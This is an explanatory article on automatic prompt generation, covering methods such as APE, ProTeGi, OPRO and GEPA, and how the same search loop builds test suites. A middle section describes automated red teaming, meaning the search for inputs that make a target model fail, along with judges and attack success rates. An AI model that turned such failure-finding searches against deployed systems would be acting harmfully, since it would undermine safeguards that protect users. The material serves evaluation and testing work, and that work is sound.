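# Automatic prompt generation with language models, and its use in building test suites

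## What is a prompt, and why have a language model write it?

A prompt is the text to which a language model responds. In automatic prompt generation, a computer program, now usually a language model itself, writes that text. Engineers use it to look for wording that makes a model do a task well, and to produce large numbers of inputs that show where a model does badly. Both uses rest on the same few ideas, which a primary-school task is enough to introduce.

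Suppose someone wants a model to turn singular nouns into plurals. They type "Write the plural form of the given word", add the word "cat", and the model returns "cats". Everything they typed is the *prompt*. The sentence that sets the task is the *instruction*, which stays the same while the noun changes. The model that receives the prompt is the *target model*. To check whether the instruction works, they need nouns whose plurals they already know, such as "cat" with "cats" and "life" with "lives". Each pair is a *test case*, which is an input plus a way to tell whether the response is a failure. A *test suite* is a collection of test cases meant to cover a stated range of behaviour. Here it might include regular nouns, nouns ending in -y, and irregular ones like "child".

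### How much the wording matters

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% right when asked for the answer straight away, and 78.7% when the researchers began its answer with "Let's think step by step". The model continued from those words by writing out its intermediate steps, and the researchers then fed the whole text back with a second short phrase to get the final number.

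They tried sixteen phrases. "Let's think about this logically" reached 74.5%, and "Let's think" reached 57.5%, about 21 points below the best phrase, "Let's think step by step". "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than no phrase. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, however, the best phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

These figures are for a 2022 model. Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it, and the phrase makes little difference on such models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of these reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test, using three prompts: the question alone, the question with an expert role and a prescribed step-by-step method, and the question with an instruction to reply with a single letter.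 Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. No model showed a statistically significant difference between the prompts, although results for the two smallest varied too much for Ku to rule out a gap of a couple of points. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises leaving out "think step by step", since it is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder. For GPT-5.5, a later model, OpenAI recommends describing the expected outcome and the criteria for success, and avoiding guidance on the steps unless the exact path matters.

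Wording can still matter. Ku compared three sensible prompts on multiple-choice questions that the best models answer almost perfectly, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Researchers find larger differences when they vary the format. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that accuracy can shift by 30 points when only the separator between the examples in a prompt changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that includes a gap of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, and a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instruction changed the models' ranking. Some of that evidence concerns old models, such as Llama-2-70B-chat, whose best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Even a model that reasons well can infer what the user wants only from the prompt, so the content of an instruction still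 matters when magic phrases are no longer needed.

### From hand-written prompts to machine-written ones

The first prompts were written by hand and were often ingenious. In 2019, researchers got a language model to summarize articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end. But writing prompts by hand relies on intuition (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*). It also takes what Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) call "onerous trial-and-error effort" in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*.

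Writing prompts by hand is laborious, and it also involves guesswork. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) compares a language model to a computer that runs programs written in plain English. People can read these programs but know little about how a particular model will process them, so they have to run an instruction to learn whether it is good. If that is right, a feeling for language, which is an expert's main advantage over a machine, matters less than one would expect, and the ability to try many wordings matters more.

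An early attempt to hand the trying to a machine did without readable language altogether. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, worked with models that fill in a blank. To have such a model judge film reviews, a person might write the review, then "this movie was", then a blank, and count "fantastic" as positive and "terrible" as negative. With that prompt a model named RoBERTa classified 85.2% of reviews correctly. AutoPrompt puts several placeholder words after the review instead and improves them one at a time:

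1. For one placeholder, it computes the gradient, which indicates how the probability of the right label would change if the numbers that represent the word changed slightly.
2. From the gradient it estimates which words in the model's vocabulary would raise that probability most, and makes a shortlist.
3. It tries each shortlisted word in the prompt, keeps the best, and repeats the process.

The best prompt the search found for RoBERTa was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and the blank, which raised accuracy to 91.4%. For BERT, an older model, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the search, which learned from thousands of labelled reviews and chose its own words to stand for "positive" and "negative", while the hand-written prompt had neither advantage. No person would have written that string or can say why it works. The method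 also needs access to the model's internal numbers, and Zhou and colleagues point out that companies increasingly offer their models through interfaces that may not give it.

Using a language model to write the prompt removes both obstacles, since the result is ordinary language and the model needs to see only text. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could infer an instruction from examples. They showed it five input-output pairs, such as "cat" and "cats", told it that a friend had received an instruction and written the outputs, and had it complete a sentence beginning "The instruction was". They did this for 24 tasks, from plurals to translation.

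To grade the results they introduced *execution accuracy*. Instead of judging how an instruction reads, they gave it to a target model with 100 inputs that the writing model had not seen, and measured how well the target did:

f(I) = (1/n) · Σ s(M(I, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here I is the instruction, M(I, xᵢ) is the target model's response to the i-th input under that instruction, yᵢ is the expected answer, and s is the mark for that response. In the simplest case, s is 1 if the response matches the expected answer and 0 otherwise. A rule that turns the target's responses into a number for ranking is called a *score function*.

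Instructions written by InstructGPT, then OpenAI's largest model trained to follow instructions, averaged 43.6 on this measure, or 65.7% of the 66.4 averaged by human annotators' instructions. The original GPT-3, which was similar in size but lacked that training, reached 9.8% of the human score. The same InstructGPT model both wrote the instructions and carried them out, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have favoured its own phrasing.

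Execution accuracy measures how well one particular model does a task when given an instruction, so a wrong or even empty instruction can score well. For plurals, InstructGPT's most common answer was "Add 's' to the end of each word", which is wrong for "life" and thousands of other nouns. It still scored well because the target model often didn't follow it literally and wrote "lives". For opposites, where "won" should give "lost", InstructGPT's most common answer was "Reverse the input". A person might guess what that meant, but the target model spelled the word backwards. When the task was to put sentences into the passive voice, GPT-3 often failed to produce any instruction and instead wrote "The friend wrote the following output:". This phrase led the target model to write more correct passives than InstructGPT's attempt to describe the task did.

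### The loop

Honovich and colleagues took whatever instruction the model produced first. If writing one costs almost nothing, it makes more sense to ask for many and keep the best. That gives a loop of four steps:

1. Propose. A *proposer model* writes a number of *candidates*, say fifty instructions for forming plurals.
2. Run. The target model responds to a set of nouns under each instruction.
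3. Score. The score function turns the responses into one number per candidate, here the share of correct plurals.
4. Select. The highest-scoring candidates stay and the rest go.

The loop can stop there, or the proposer model can receive the surviving prompts and a request for similar ones. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as a general framework in which systems differ mainly in how they carry out each step. Zhou and colleagues' Automatic Prompt Engineer is the standard early example.

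If someone picks the best of fifty instructions by their results on twenty nouns, the winner will have scored well partly through luck, and its score will overstate how well it works. Some examples should therefore be set aside from the start for a final test. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recent version of the loop with three separate sets of examples. The proposer model receives the current prompt and the questions from the first set that were answered incorrectly with it, then writes revisions. Results on the second set determine which revision is kept. After at most three rounds, the chosen prompt is tested on the third set, which has played no part in the search, and only that result counts as its accuracy. The first two sets together held 100 to 300 examples.

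### One good prompt or many failures

The same loop can produce tests if the candidates are inputs instead of instructions and a candidate scores highly when the target model gets it wrong.

| Step | To find a good prompt | To find failures |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Instructions for forming plurals | Nouns that may trip the model up |
| Run | The target answers the same nouns under each instruction | The target answers each noun under one fixed instruction |
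| Score | Share of plurals that are right | Whether the plural is wrong |
| Select | The single best instruction | Every noun that fails, without near-duplicates |

The last row shows why the two searches differ in kind. Someone looking for a prompt needs only one, so it doesn't matter if the final ten candidates are all rewordings of the same excellent instruction. But someone looking for failures who finds ten thousand nouns, all ending in -f and all wrong in the same way, has found one fault and may know nothing about "child" or "sheep". A test search therefore needs *coverage*, the share of the possible failures that its test cases reach, and searching only for high scores does not ensure it. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used one model to write questions that would expose another's failures, therefore sought test cases that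 were diverse as well as effective.

Test cases also have to be *valid*, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure and have correct expected answers. If the expected answer for "octopus" is "octopi" and the target replies "octopuses", the test case wrongly records a failure. A low score usually eliminates a poor candidate instruction, but an invalid test case looks like a success for the tester because it appears to have found a failure.

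*Red teaming*, a term borrowed from military exercises, is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes both manual approaches, in which people write the inputs themselves or fill in templates, and automated ones, in which a model generates the inputs. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more broadly, as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology object that people apply the term to every sort of AI testing, when red teaming is a single phase of a longer process.

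Checking a plural only requires comparing it with the expected word. Most failures that red teams care about, such as an insulting reply, have no expected answer to compare against, so a *judge* has to label each response as a failure or not. The judge is either a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) or a general language model. The results will include harmless replies if the judge is too strict and miss real failures if it is too lenient.

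Testers usually report their results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which they made the target model fail. The choice of unit can greatly change the rate. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of a hundred scenarios and succeeds exactly once in every scenario. The rate is 10% if measured by attempts and 100% if measured by scenarios. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which method of attack is stronger, come from comparing rates that measure different things, or that measure the same thing badly.

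## How does a language model propose and select prompts?

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), the method of Zhou and colleagues, runs the whole loop in a simple form, and later methods mostly replace one of its steps with something more elaborate. Its aim is to find the instruction ρ with the highest expected score:

ρ* = arg max E[f(ρ, Q, A)]

Q is an input, such as "child", and A is the correct output, "children". The function f is the target model's score on that pair under the instruction ρ. E is the average over all the pairs the task could produce, and arg max picks the instruction with the highest average. Nobody can solve this exactly, because there are too many possible instructions and no complete list of inputs. APE therefore tries only instructions to which a language model assigns high probability, and estimates each one's average score from a sample of pairs.

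### The APE procedure

APE generates candidate prompts in one of two ways. In *forward generation*, the proposer model reads the examples and then writes the instruction, as in the experiments of Honovich and colleagues. The instruction has to come last because most language models write only from left to right, although in ordinary text instructions usually come first. *Reverse generation* uses a model that can fill a gap anywhere in a text. The model receives a passage that begins "I instructed my friend to", followed by a blank and then the examples, and it fills in the blank. When Zhou and colleagues used a template from another of their experiments for the passage around the blank, results improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

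The researchers compared two scoring functions. Execution accuracy counts right answers, while the log probability of the right answer, log P(A | [ρ; Q]), measures how likely the target model was to write A after reading the instruction and the input. Suppose the target model writes "childs" instead of "children" under two different instructions. Both instructions get zero for execution accuracy, but if the model gave "children" a probability of 30% under one and 1% under the other, the first gets a higher log probability. The researchers expected this finer scale to help when most candidates are poor. But when they scored 250 instructions for each of 24 tasks both ways, execution accuracy agreed better with performance on test data, so they made it the default. Execution accuracy is also easier to get, because when Pryzant and colleagues wrote in 2023, users could not see the probabilities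 from many of the most powerful models, including GPT-4.

Running the candidates costs more than writing them, because the target model has to reread each instruction with every example. The largest proposer models cost the most per word but were the cheapest to use overall because they wrote shorter instructions, a result that Zhou and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

APE filters candidates in stages to reduce the number of responses it needs. It scores every candidate on a small subset of the training examples, drops those below a threshold, then scores the rest on a fresh subset and updates their running averages. Once only a few are left, it scores them on the whole training set. Scoring fifty candidates on 100 examples each would take 5,000 responses. If all fifty are scored on 10 examples, the best twenty on another 20, and the best five on the remaining 70, the total is 1,250.

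In an optional last step, the proposer model writes variations on the surviving instructions. Zhou and colleagues call the version with this step *iterative* APE.

### How many candidates are enough?

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 4 to 128 on six tasks. The selected instruction became more accurate as the number grew, though the gains shrank, and it matched human-written instructions at 64 candidates. They made 50 the default.

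A simple calculation gives a curve of much the same shape. Suppose that 5% of the instructions a proposer model writes are good enough. The chance that n candidates all fail is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 19% for 4 candidates, 92% for 50, 96% for 64 and 99.9% for 128. Doubling from 64 to 128 candidates therefore adds less than four percentage points.

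The 5% is invented, and the real share depends on the task and the proposer. For forming plurals, all 250 instructions from the largest InstructGPT model had reasonable accuracy. For a harder task, picking out the words in a sentence that start with a given letter, half of the instructions were off-topic. If only 1% of proposals are good enough, fifty candidates give a 39% chance of success, and it takes about 250 to reach 92%. The formula also assumes the candidates are independent. Fifty rewordings of one bad idea improve the odds little more than one attempt does, so a proposer that repeats itself needs a larger n.

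With resampling, the average quality of the candidates rose for about three rounds and then levelled off, but the best instruction tended to stay the same. APE uses only the best instruction, so a higher average has little value. Resampling brought a slight gain on tasks where APE had fallen short of human instructions and almost none elsewhere, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of the default method.

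### How noise picks the wrong winner

The calculation above assumes that the program can identify a good instruction, but with few examples it often can't. Suppose it scores fifty candidates on ten examples each, and one candidate makes the target model right 90% of the time while the other forty-nine make it right 80% of the time. The best instruction gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Each of the others does so with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so on average about five of them get a perfect score. If the program breaks ties at random, it picks the best instruction only about 6% of the time, compared with 2% if it chose a candidate at random without scoring. It will also nearly always report 100% accuracy for an instruction whose true accuracy is 80%.

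With 100 examples for each candidate, the best instruction ranks first about two times in three. That is a large improvement, but it takes ten times as many responses. Staged filtering needs fewer responses because the early rounds only have to avoid eliminating the best instruction. In this case, the best instruction ranks among the top twenty after ten examples about three times in four.

Pryzant and colleagues went further and treated selection as a *bandit problem*, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines, knows none of their payouts and wants to find the best with as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate is a machine, and testing it on a few examples is a pull. One of the rules they tried, the upper confidence bound, always tests the candidate with the highest value of

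Q(p) + c · √(log t / N(p))

where Q(p) is the average score of prompt p so far, N(p) is how often the program has tested it, t is the number of rounds so far and c is a constant that sets how much to favour little-tested prompts. A candidate can thus earn another test through good results or because the program knows little about it. With a budget of 50 evaluations per prompt, this rule led to prompts with an F1 score of 0.85 for spotting attempts to get round a chatbot's rules, compared with 0.77 when every candidate got an equal share. (F1 combines how many of the true cases a classifier finds with how many of its alarms are correct, and 1 is perfect.) For spotting false political statements the scores were 0.66 and 0.61.

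Testing prompts cannot correct for a score function that rewards the wrong outputs. For example, APE's highest-scoring instruction for finding rhymes was to capitalize the first letter of the word. This returns the same word, and it scored perfectly because every word rhymes with itself.

### Criticism in place of rewording

When APE looks for variations, it rewords what it has and hopes for the best. Pryzant and colleagues call such a search "directionless". Their own method, ProTeGi, shows the proposer model where the current prompt went wrong. One step works as follows:

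1. The target model answers 64 training examples under the current prompt, and the program collects the errors.
2. For each group of four errors, the proposer writes four reasons why the prompt might have caused them.
3. For each reason, the proposer edits the prompt to fix the problem, then writes two paraphrases of the edited version.
4. The program draws eight of the new prompts at random for each old one, scores them with the bandit rule and carries the best four into the next step.

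The researchers call the reasons *textual gradients*, after the numerical gradients that AutoPrompt uses to choose words and that developers use to train models. One of their starting prompts asked whether a text was hate speech. The target model wrongly classified a bitter comment about a light prison sentence as hate speech, and the criticism was that the prompt assumed hate speech is always explicit. The edited prompt asked whether the text targeted a group for its religion, gender or other characteristics. This edit is sensible, since the comment didn't target a group in that way, but it has little to do with the criticism. Another edit made a prompt too narrow. The original prompt, for detecting attempts to break a chatbot's rules, had missed a request about one particular crime, and the edited prompt asked only about that crime.

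Keeping four prompts at each step, a method called *beam search*, also improved results. When the researchers kept only the best prompt, with the same budget, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.82 on the chatbot task and from 0.67 to 0.63 on the false-statement task. Over four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average and on an APE-style search by 3.9%. Performance on test data peaked after about three steps. The researchers attributed this to overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely) or to the search getting stuck on a prompt that was decent but not the best.

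ProTeGi improves a single prompt. *TextGrad* (2024) extends the idea to systems in which one model's output feeds the next. For example, one prompt might make a model write a search query, and another might make it answer a question from the documents that the search returns. If the answer is wrong, either prompt could be at fault. TextGrad represents the prompts and intermediate texts as a network and works backwards from the final evaluation. For each text, a language model is given the feedback already collected and how the system produced the text, and it writes feedback on the texts that went into it. Criticism of the answer leads to criticism of the query, and then of the prompt that produced the query. This copies backpropagation, the procedure for computing gradients in neural networks.

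### Learning from earlier attempts

A proposer model can also learn from the scores alone, without being told why an instruction did well. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO, a method in which the model receives a few examples of the task and a list of earlier instructions with their training accuracy, sorted from worst to best. The model then writes up to eight new instructions meant to score higher, and the program tests them and adds them to the list.

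The researchers tested whether models can do this on a problem with a known solution. They hid the slope and intercept of a straight line and showed the model earlier guesses at the two values, with the error of each guess, but not the formula. When the error fell as the second value went from 7 to 6 to 5, GPT-4 was likely to try 4 next. It found the hidden values in about 4 steps when they lay in the middle of the initial guesses and in about 50 when they lay farthest away. The method failed on larger problems. When asked for the shortest route through 50 points, GPT-4 produced routes 11% longer than the best, and GPT-3.5 produced routes 133% longer.

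Different proposer models wrote prompts in noticeably different styles. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a version of Google's PaLM 2 proposed "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", and the target model scored 80.2% with it. Another version proposed "Break this down", which scored 79.9%. The researchers wanted the list of past attempts to let the model build on what worked while leaving it free to try something new. They adjusted this balance through the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more or less varied, and they asked for several instructions per step so that one bad batch would not misdirect the search.

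OPRO needs a capable model to propose prompts. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), subtitled "The Limitations of Small-Scale LLMs as Optimizers", ran it for 100 iterations with Gemini-Pro and with LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) likewise reports that results depend strongly on the model and that smaller models have trouble using a long history.

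Other researchers borrowed from evolution: they have a language model alter some prompts in a population (mutation) and combine parts of others (crossover), then keep the better ones. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, describe both EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder this way. According to *Promptbreeder* (2023), each member of PromptBreeder's population typically consists of two prompts for the task and a *mutation-prompt*, an instruction that tells the model how to alter them and might, for example, ask for a simpler version. The mutation-prompts also evolve, so the program searches for good prompts and good ways of improving them at the same time.

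All these methods have to run a candidate to learn how good it is, which becomes impractical when a system has several prompts. With two prompts, and ten possible instructions and ten possible sets of worked examples for each, there are 10,000 combinations. MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues presented in 2024, tests some combinations and fits a statistical model to predict the scores of the others. It then uses those predictions to choose which combination to test next. The predictions take little compute, and most combinations never have to be run, but a poor prediction can cause MIPRO to skip a good combination.

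### Reflection and a varied pool of candidates

A score of zero gives a proposer model very little information. If the target was writing a computer program, the error message gives much more, and the target's own reasoning may show where it went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer the score, the error message, the target's reasoning and the current prompt, and has it work out which part of the prompt helped or hurt before it writes a revision. The paper calls this *reflection*. GEPA then compares the old and new prompts on a small batch of examples. If the new one does better, GEPA adds it to the pool of candidates and scores it on a larger validation set.

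So far this resembles ProTeGi with richer feedback. The larger change concerns which prompt to revise next. The obvious choice is the one with the best average, but then the search can spend its whole budget on small changes to one idea. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that does best on at least one example, unless another prompt is at least as good on every example and better on some. The prompts that remain form a *Pareto front*. Take three instructions for plurals, tested on four nouns:

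| Instruction | cat | city | box | child | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | 3 |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 |

The program drops C because A gets every noun right that C does, and more. It keeps B despite its low total because only B gets "child" right. The program then picks the next prompt to revise at random, weighting each prompt by the number of nouns on which it is among the best. This gives A a three in five chance and B a two in five chance. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest total would never return to B, and would lose whatever B contains about irregular nouns.

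Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule by changing only how GEPA chooses which prompt to revise. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four tasks. The average score was 48.84 without optimization, 54.89 when GEPA always revised the best prompt, 53.95 with a beam of four prompts, and 61.28 with the Pareto front. So the choice of which prompt to revise accounts for about half of the total gain.

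GEPA's developers also compared complete methods on six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from OpenAI. GEPA raised the average score from 53.03 to 65.22, TextGrad to 59.14 and the second version of MIPRO to 58.67. The results vary a good deal by task. With Qwen3 8B, MIPRO lowered the score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 27.33 to 20.00. On the same problems, GEPA reached 32.00 and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's internal numbers rather than its prompt, reached 38.00. GEPA beat reinforcement learning on the other five tasks, using at most 7,051 scored runs of the system, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of GEPA's runs were used for selection, to score candidates on the validation set, and gave the proposer no feedback.

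### Are textual gradients really gradients?

If criticism works like a gradient, it should carry information from the training examples into the prompt. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about who is lying. Each run started from a simple prompt and went through ten rounds of criticism and revision. In some runs, the researchers adopted each new prompt without checking it, and they did 30 of these per configuration. In the others, the model wrote three versions per round, and the researchers adopted the best only if it beat the old prompt on separate validation questions. These runs cost more, so they did only five per configuration.

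One experiment replaced the correct answers in the training examples with wrong ones. The researchers found no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three tasks, whereas a neural network trained this way would learn the errors. Leaving the answers out altogether lowered accuracy only on the logic puzzles, in the runs without validation. When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds on the same 30 examples, accuracy stayed about where it had been after the first ten. With real gradients, accuracy on the training examples would have kept rising while accuracy on new ones stalled or fell. Training on consistently wrong answers did not produce a prompt that reproduced them either.

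The chain of separate requests that imitates backpropagation also helped little. The researchers compared it with a single request to write a better prompt based on the results, and the chain did significantly better only on the logic puzzles without validation. On the science questions and the arithmetic, even asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any data produced a better prompt than the starting one.

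Melcer and colleagues think that the revised prompts mostly supply general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to avoid the length limit. Such advice doesn't depend on the correct answer to any particular question, which would explain why wrong answers did so little damage. They also found that one very successful prompt for the logic puzzles got most of its advantage from a section with the false claim that the puzzles always have a definite answer. The claim helped because "unknown" is rarely correct, and the model had been giving that answer far too often. The section came from a mistake by a second model, which was judging the answers and had marked a correct "unknown" as an error.

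In a further test on the same puzzles, choosing the best of five candidates did significantly better than accepting every revision, but checking a single new version against the old one did not. The advantage apparently came from having more candidates to choose from, much as in the best-of-n calculation, and not from rejecting bad revisions.

Feedback still seemed useful on the arithmetic task, where methods that used it beat those that revised the prompt without it. Correct answers may also matter. With 30 runs the researchers had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, but with five runs only 12%, so the finding rests on the runs without validation. On the arithmetic task, wrong answers in the validation set lowered accuracy in one of the two comparisons, which hints that correct answers matter for selection. The study covers one model, and its results conflict with those of Yang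 and colleagues, who saw steady improvement over many steps with older models. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a newer model writes an elaborate prompt at the first attempt, leaving less for later rounds to add. The evidence is strong enough to reject the literal analogy with training a neural network, at least for this model, so a developer should not expect more rounds or more training data to help in the same way.

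### Better selection from fewer examples

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, ask why the search works well on some tasks and fails on others, and trace the answer to noise. Suppose N prompts each produce M responses to one question, and prompt n is right with probability pₙ. The expected variance of their measured scores, a measure of how far apart they lie, then has two parts:

((N − 1)/N²) · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

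The first part comes from luck and shrinks as M grows. The second part reflects real differences between the prompts, where p̄ is the average of the pₙ. In the earlier example of fifty instructions with ten responses each, luck contributes about eighty times as much as the real differences.

The researchers measured both the real differences between 16 prompts and the noise, using Qwen3-4B, another small open model. The real differences were larger than the noise on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. On the 2024 AIME problems, the noise was larger. Their search used reinforcement learning to train the proposer model to write better prompts, while the target model stayed fixed. The search made steady progress on the IFBench training examples but none on the 30 AIME problems.

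On AIME, adding more problems made it harder to distinguish real differences between prompts from noise, although more examples usually help. For example, one prompt might raise the success rate on an algebra problem from 50% to 70% and lower it on a geometry problem from 50% to 30%, while another does the reverse. The choice of prompt matters for each problem, but both prompts average 50%. As the researchers added problems, the real differences between prompts shrank faster than the noise did. On IFBench, the ratio of real differences to noise held steady because a prompt that helps with one request usually helps with others.

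Gao and colleagues' method, p1, therefore looks for the few questions that best separate good prompts from bad. It estimates the real differences between prompts on every possible pair of questions (435 pairs in a set of 30) and trains only on the pair where they are largest. Training on two problems from AIME 2024 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.03% to 54.01%. Training on all 30 gave 47.24%, and GEPA gave 46.87%. These figures average 64 responses to each question, so luck in the responses is unlikely to explain the differences. GEPA did not help here, but it gained ten points on the same test with GPT-4.1 Mini in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that results for one target model are a poor guide to results for another. Gao and colleagues also compared the prompts. GEPA's contained geometry facts that seemed to come from particular training problems, while p1's contained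 instructions to think aloud and include doubts and dead ends.

Training on two examples does not always work well. The second-ranked pair brought accuracy to only 50.10%, and training on a single problem gave 47.81% or 44.95%, depending on the problem. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair added little more than one point. On IFBench, the full set of 64 examples led to 39.46%, against 35.37% with one example and 35.03% without optimization. The analysis assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. Gao and colleagues say it is not yet clear when a prompt that does well on a small subset will also do well on the whole task.

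## Are machine-written prompts as good as human-written ones?

Zhou and colleagues called language models "human-level prompt engineers" in the title of their paper. They meant that APE's prompts worked as well as prompts people had written, not that the target model did the tasks as well as a person. The significance of this claim depends on who wrote the human prompts and how hard they tried.

### What "human-level" meant in 2022

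Zhou and colleagues first tested APE on the 24 tasks of Honovich and colleagues. InstructGPT did at least as well with APE's instruction as with the human one on every task. The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest, was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human ones. The second test used 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models. APE's prompts did better than the human ones on 13 tasks, equally well on four and worse on four. The often-quoted figure of 17 out of 21 counts the tasks where APE's prompts did better or equally well.

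BIG-Bench scores can be put on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the performance of a human expert. InstructGPT averaged about 16 with the human prompts and about 22 with APE's, so a "human-level" prompt could still leave it far below human level at the task. The human prompts were sometimes easy to beat, since InstructGPT did worse than guessing with five of them. A third of APE's total gain came from one task, counting objects, where the score rose from 2 to 44.

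For the first 24 tasks, the human instructions were the dataset's own annotations, checked by hand for correctness. For BIG-Bench, they were the default prompts in the task files. Neither set came from an expert trying to get the best performance out of InstructGPT. An annotator writes an accurate description of the task without testing alternatives, whereas APE picks the best of fifty candidate instructions.

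Most of APE's advantage seems to come from its extra attempts at writing an instruction. Zhou and colleagues also tested Honovich and colleagues' method, which keeps the first instruction the model writes, and APE beat it on every task. A person given fifty attempts and a score for each might also have written a better instruction, but the study didn't test this.

Some of the winning instructions also seem odd as descriptions of their tasks. The winning instruction for translation into German was to use the German cognate of each word (a related word, as "Haus" is to "house"), and it scored 82%. For identifying which of two sentences states the cause, the winning instruction was to write the sentence that comes first chronologically, and it scored 84%. A teacher would probably avoid both instructions, since many English words, for example, have no German cognate. One of the 24 successes,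 on rhymes, came from the instruction to capitalize the word.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a better phrase than "Let's think step by step". To build a dataset for the search, they had InstructGPT solve problems using that phrase and kept the solutions with correct answers. They then searched for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made those solutions most probable. The best one began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and added that the purpose was to be certain of the answer. With it, InstructGPT got 82.0% right on MultiArith, compared with 78.7% for the original phrase, and 43.0% on GSM8K, compared with 40.7%. But the new phrase helped on only six of twelve reasoning tasks. The human-written phrase had already brought far larger gains on both MultiArith and GSM8K.

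The human-written instructions did better in one situation, when the model changed. Performance dropped significantly when Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 the instructions they had found for InstructGPT, or the reverse, and using a human-written instruction reduced the drop. APE fits a prompt to one model, so changing models would probably require running the search again.

### Comparisons with more serious opponents

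*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes a case study of a prompt engineer who tried to get a model to detect "entrapment" in people's posts, the feeling that there is no way out, which is part of a suicidal crisis. His first prompt reached an F1 score of 0.40. After 32 steps of trying different techniques, his best prompt reached 0.53 on the development data. The researchers also ran DSPy, a programming framework that includes several prompt optimizers. After 16 iterations, it produced a prompt that scored 0.548 on the test set, much better than the engineer's prompts did there. That prompt was mostly labelled examples, and its only description of the task was the one the engineer had started with.

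The engineer's own progress depended a good deal on luck. He had accidentally pasted a background email from a professor into the prompt twice. F1 fell to 0.45 when he removed the second copy, and also when he replaced the names in the email. Repeat runs could shift a score by as much as 0.04, which explains only part of these drops. Like an optimizer, he was following scores without knowing the reasons for them, but he ran far fewer trials.

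He also drifted from the purpose of the task. Because the model flagged too many posts, he told it to flag only explicit statements of feeling trapped. Clinical experts who had looked at the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly, and missing someone at risk may do more harm than a false alarm. DSPy never received that instruction, and its prompt caught 95% of the true cases, although fewer than 40% of the posts it flagged were correct. The high detection rate was partly luck, because DSPy was maximizing F1, which weights misses and false alarms equally, and the researchers think that is probably wrong for this problem.

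The case study covers one engineer and one task, and DSPy used a different version of GPT-4 from the one he had chosen. The researchers concluded that combining automated search with human revision worked best.

A comparison in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) also favours the optimizer, at least for weaker models. The researchers started with a one-line prompt for an expert labelling task and expanded it by hand to about ten lines, using guidelines and reasoning steps they had documented in calibration sessions. MIPRO expanded the same line to about forty. The manual version raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 from 0.29 to 0.35, while MIPRO's version raised it above the human benchmark of 0.68. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, reached 0.85 with the ten-line prompt. The researchers think MIPRO covered unusual cases that manual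 refinement might have missed. However, MIPRO's prompt was also four times as long, and people could have written more than ten lines.

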